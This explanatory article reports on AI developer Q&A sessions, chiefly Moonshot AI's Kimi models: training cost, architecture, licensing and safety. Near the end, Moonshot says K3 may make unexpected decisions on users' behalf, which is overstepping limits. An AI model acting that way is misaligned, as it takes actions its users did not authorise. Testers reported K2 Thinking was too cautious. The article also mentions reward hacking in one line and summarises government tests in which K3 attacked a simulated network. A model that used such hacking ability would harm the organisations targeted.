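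Beginners asked where to start. After their question, AINews lists typical settings for QLoRA on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are probably its own suggestions. Unsloth already offered free notebooks, ready-made programs that a beginner can run in a browser. It has since released the promised Studio. *Compression at the Edge* (Alexiuk, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a web interface, alongside a desktop application for Windows, macOS and Linux.

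AINews mentions no question about how Unsloth pays for this work. Y Combinator's *Unsloth AI* lists a team of eight and shows that the company joined the start-up investor's programme in summer 2024.

AINews also does not mention any question about misuse, although the issue bears more directly on Unsloth than on the other two teams. Software that halves the time and memory needed for fine-tuning makes it cheaper to produce the forum's "uncensored" models, and also cheaper for a hospital to adapt a model to its own records. Unsloth cannot know what people train on their own machines.

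## Moonshot AI on training cost, openness and danger

Moonshot AI, which was founded in Beijing in 2023, held its first session on 10 November 2025, starting at midnight Beijing time. Co-founders Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin answered questions four days after the company released Kimi K2 Thinking. More answers are available from this session than from the earlier ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Founder's AMA Recap* reproduces six exchanges that the company chose, none of which deals with training cost, the licence or safety. Journalists reported other exchanges.

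### A trillion parameters at 4 bits

Kimi K2 Thinking is a version of Kimi K2 that reasons at length and uses tools such as web search. It has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Its size is 594 GB, compared with 1.03 TB for the original K2 (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*).

The file is smaller because Moonshot trained the model to work at 4 bits. In quantization-aware training, the model uses rounded weights while it is still learning, so it can adapt to the rounding errors. *China's Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking to Take on GPT-5* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Moonshot rounded only the experts. This largely explains why the file is bigger than the 500 GB that a trillion 4-bit parameters would need.

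One developer ran K2 Thinking on two Apple computers with 512 GB of memory each, at about 15 tokens per second. At that speed a 3,500-token answer takes nearly four minutes, and its answers tend to be long. The team told a member that the model's training "favors relatively more thinking tokens to achieve the best results". Yang said later versions would use fewer.

### The $4.6 million figure

CNBC had reported that K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train, citing one unnamed source, but could not verify the figure. A post in another subreddit, titled "China trained a GPT-5 competitor (Kimi K2) for only $4.6 million", reached a score of 1,196, according to AI News. One commenter there was sceptical because earlier figures for DeepSeek had been misleading.

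Yang told the AMA that the reported $4.6 million cost of training Kimi K2 "is not an official number", according to Lv (2025) in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*. Yang said the cost was hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments". Lv does not report Yang giving another figure or saying whether $4.6 million was too high or too low.

A rough calculation shows what that amount could buy. The usual rule of thumb for the arithmetic in a training run is:

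operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

A pretraining run with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, that takes 2 million chip-hours, or $4 million at an assumed $2 per hour. So $4.6 million is a believable price for one such run, but it would leave very little for smaller test runs, failed runs, data or salaries.

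It isn't clear which training the figure covers. CNBC applies it to K2 Thinking, which Moonshot made by training K2 further, while The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* applies it to "the Kimi K2 model".

The team was more forthcoming about hardware, saying it used Nvidia H800 chips connected by InfiniBand, a fast type of network. Nvidia designed the H800 for China under American export rules, with slower links between chips than the H100 has. Slow links are a particular problem when training a mixture-of-experts model. The Information reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Moonshot later trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that included the newer Blackwell generation, despite American restrictions.

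### Muon and the scaling ladder

Members also asked about Muon, the optimizer that Moonshot used. An optimizer is the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The standard choice, AdamW, sets the size of the step for each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole grid of weights at once:

1. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, which show how to change the weights to reduce the error. Call this grid M.
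2. It factors M into U × S × Vᵀ, where U and V hold the directions of change and S holds their strengths.
3. It discards S and updates the weights with the directions alone:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × U × Vᵀ

A few strong directions can dominate an ordinary update. Muon gives all directions the same strength, so the model also learns from patterns that are rarer in the data. In practice, Muon approximates the second and third steps because exact factoring would be slow.

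Few other developers had tried the Muon optimizer on very large models. Zhou said that Moonshot had eliminated dozens of other optimizers before choosing it, according to zhangxinyue, whose quotations seem to paraphrase the replies loosely. The team tested Muon on what it calls a scaling ladder, where it first tries a change on a small model and compares the result with the existing design. As long as the change keeps helping, the team repeats the test on successively larger models, up to full size.

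The ladder saves money because the cost of a run depends on both the size of the model and the amount of data. A test with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens costs 1% of the full run. But forty failed tests at that size would cost 40% as much as the final run, and a figure for the final run alone leaves that spending out.

At Moonshot's second AMA, in January 2026, Zhou said that most ideas that work at small scale fail at larger scale. Zhou described how the team had hurried to put a new attention design, Kimi Linear, into the previous generation of models. It failed at a certain size, and the team spent months debugging it.

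Moonshot still uses Muon, and trained Kimi K3 with a variant that updates each attention head separately. Zhangxinyue reports that Moonshot declined to give details of its datasets in the November session, so members could not follow its recipe as they could Hugging Face's or Ai2's. But when one asked whether K2's distinctive creative writing was intentional, the team confirmed that style was "an important part of our post-training data and eval".

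### Kimi Delta Attention

The design that had failed on the ladder became the main subject of questions about the next model. Its central part is Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Instead of storing keys and values for every token, as ordinary attention does, KDA keeps a single grid of numbers that stays the same size however long the text is. For each new token, it updates the grid in two steps:

faded memory = old memory, with each row multiplied by its own factor between 0 and 1

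new memory = faded memory + β × key × (new value − value already stored under that key)

The first step lets old information fade. The second writes only the difference between the stored value and the new one, and β controls how much of that difference it writes. If the text says a meeting is on Tuesday and later moves it to Thursday, the model can correct the stored day instead of adding the new one on top of it.

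An earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, used one fading factor for each attention head. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that when another team replaced Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The result supports KDA over Gated DeltaNet, but the test did not compare KDA with full attention.

A fixed-size memory cannot hold every detail of a long document, so Moonshot combines KDA with some layers of full attention, which can look up the exact earlier text. When a member asked about the advantage, the team replied that these hybrids "perform better than full MLA with ROPE in our apples-to-apples comparison". MLA is a form of full attention that stores its keys and values in compressed form, and RoPE is a common way of encoding word order. The team said the hybrid also made pretraining and reinforcement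 learning faster and let it serve more users.

The reply leaves open whether all of the gain comes from KDA, because Moonshot's hybrid also removes RoPE from the full-attention layers. *Kimi Linear*, the company's technical report on the design, claims that the hybrid beats full attention on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning.

### Alternating between thinking and tools

When asked about the hardest part of making K2 Thinking, the team named "the interleaved 'think - tool - think - tool' mode", in which the model reasons, runs a search or a program, and reasons about the result before choosing the next step. Moonshot advertises that the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row.

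Small error rates matter a lot over that many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With a 99.9% success rate per step, the chance rises to about 82%. A model that detects its mistakes can do better, which is a good reason to have it reason between calls.

The software that runs a model can also degrade its output. AI News reports that Moonshot found accuracy differences of more than 20 percentage points between companies hosting K2 Thinking, and was publishing a tool for checking them. Programs that use K3 must send back all of the model's earlier reasoning with each new request, or the quality of its output may become very unstable.

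### The joke about dangerous models

One member asked whether Moonshot might keep a larger model closed. According to the Chinese news site 36Kr, Moonshot jokingly replied that it might if models became more dangerous. 36Kr translated and merged the answers, so this is only the gist of the reply.

Even if the reply was serious, it commits Moonshot to very little. The reply allows for withholding weights because of danger, which many of the forum's members do not accept as a reason. But it does not specify which abilities would be dangerous, how to test for them or who would decide. It also does not promise the release of safe models. Yang came closer to such a promise by telling members that the company would keep to its open-source strategy.

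Kimi K3 was a test of both remarks. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as K2. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after launching the model on its own service, so it evidently did not consider size alone a reason to keep them closed.

K3 is also better at hacking than earlier open models, though well behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2% for K3, 24.4% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 never gained full control of a target, while the American models did so in 20 tasks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores measure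 what the models can do, which may be more than they will do for the public.

K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network. The agencies judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", given instructions and initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Nobody defended the simulated network. A real company might have noticed and stopped the attack, but many small ones have no one monitoring their networks. It is hard to tell from Moonshot's public remarks what abilities would count as dangerous enough if these did not.

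### Filters and censorship

Most of the safety questions journalists reported came from people who wanted fewer restrictions. Some testers found K2 Thinking too cautious, or too positive in scenes of conflict. According to zhangxinyue, Zhou agreed that cutting unnecessary filtering while keeping the model safe was a persistent challenge. The team was open to changing its policy on mature content if it had reliable age checks. Such checks could work on Moonshot's own website, but not on a copy of the model running on someone's computer.

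Neither Lv nor zhangxinyue mentions any question about safety tests before release or political censorship. Members who wrote to the model in English may have had little reason to ask about censorship. CAISI found K2 Thinking "highly censored in Chinese", at rates similar to the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

### From attribution to a contract

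K2 Thinking came with the same modified MIT licence as K2. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) adds one condition to the standard text. A commercial product or service that uses the model must prominently display the name "Kimi K2" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The condition also covers models that others derive from K2, and it requires no payment. The published accounts of the session include no question about it.

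Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, kept a modified MIT licence with attribution. K3 has its own licence with a stricter condition, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. If a business sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $20 million over twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The K2 threshold was $20 million in a single month, and a business that crossed it only had to display a name.

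The change hardly affects someone who runs K3 privately, and companies can still use it internally for free. It does affect people who rent access from a hosting company, as most members would have to do with a model this large. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. On release day, seven companies already offered K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price.

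Interconnected also points out a legal risk. American officials might struggle to stop a company from downloading a free file, but they could block or sanction a business contract with Moonshot. A condition meant to bring in money could therefore make K3 harder to get in the United States.

Moonshot kept its word on releasing weights, though on narrower terms than in November 2025. Willison credits the company for describing K3 as "open weight" rather than calling the licence open source.

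### The forecasts and the later models

Moonshot's technical forecasts were largely accurate. When members asked when K3 would be released, the team joked that it would arrive "before Sam's trillion-dollar data center is built", referring to OpenAI's Sam Altman. K3 came out eight months later.

| Subject | Reply in November 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | "Yes, we are working on it" | Yes | Yes |
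| Longer context | Would "revisit" it in the future | No, still 256,000 tokens | Yes, 1,048,576 tokens |
| KDA | Related ideas "likely" in K3 | No | Yes, in 69 of 93 layers |

Moonshot added vision to K2 in only eleven weeks. It trained the model on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text, according to Willison (2026) in *Kimi K2.5*. The review *Kimi K2.5* (2026) notes that the rest of the design stayed the same as K2's.

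The forecasts about KDA and longer context turned out to be connected. In November a member who wanted to use Kimi for legal work asked for a context window (the amount of text the model can consider at once) of a million tokens. The team said it had built one before, but it was "too expensive to serve". Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, *Kimi K3*, lists full attention in 24 of the model's 93 layers. Only those layers store keys and values for every token, so this part of the memory is about a quarter of what it would be with full attention throughout. K3 can therefore handle four times as much text as K2.5 with a similar amount of memory per layer.

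A model that accepts a million tokens may not use them all well. On BrowseComp, for example, K3 scored 90.4 with the full window and 91.2 when software condensed the history at 300,000 tokens.

### Smaller models and reinforcement learning

At the January session, members pressed for a model small enough to run themselves. Michael Nuñez covered the session for VentureBeat in *Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms*. One member asked for models of 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters, and a co-host answered, "Requests well received!" Another asked for 100 billion. The team suggested 200 or 300 billion instead, which it thought would keep the model above a "usability threshold" on many tasks. At 4 bits per parameter, a model that size takes up 100 to 150 GB and needs at least four 32 GB graphics cards.

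This was only a suggestion, whereas Z.ai had promised a small model. Moonshot's next flagship, K3, was far larger. K2 Thinking ran on a pair of Apple computers, but K3 takes up 1.56 TB and would need at least four of them. It also has 104 billion active parameters, more than three times as many as K2, so it would run much more slowly on the same hardware. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. In the launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI boasts that Kimi models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. By then the company was discussing an even larger K4, according to The Information.

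Size may limit how many people use these models, but it isn't the only factor. CAISI found that K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its first month, though R1 is also far too large for a home computer.

Another member asked in January whether Moonshot was moving computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The team said spending on reinforcement learning would keep growing and that it expected new training objectives, "especially in the agent space". It left questions about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly, to a later technical report.

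Moonshot traces a fault in K3 to this kind of priority. The model's training emphasised long, difficult tasks, so it "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when instructions are unclear or something minor goes wrong. Moonshot advises writing explicit limits into the model's instructions. The company could add these itself on its own service, but anyone running the downloaded weights has to add their own.
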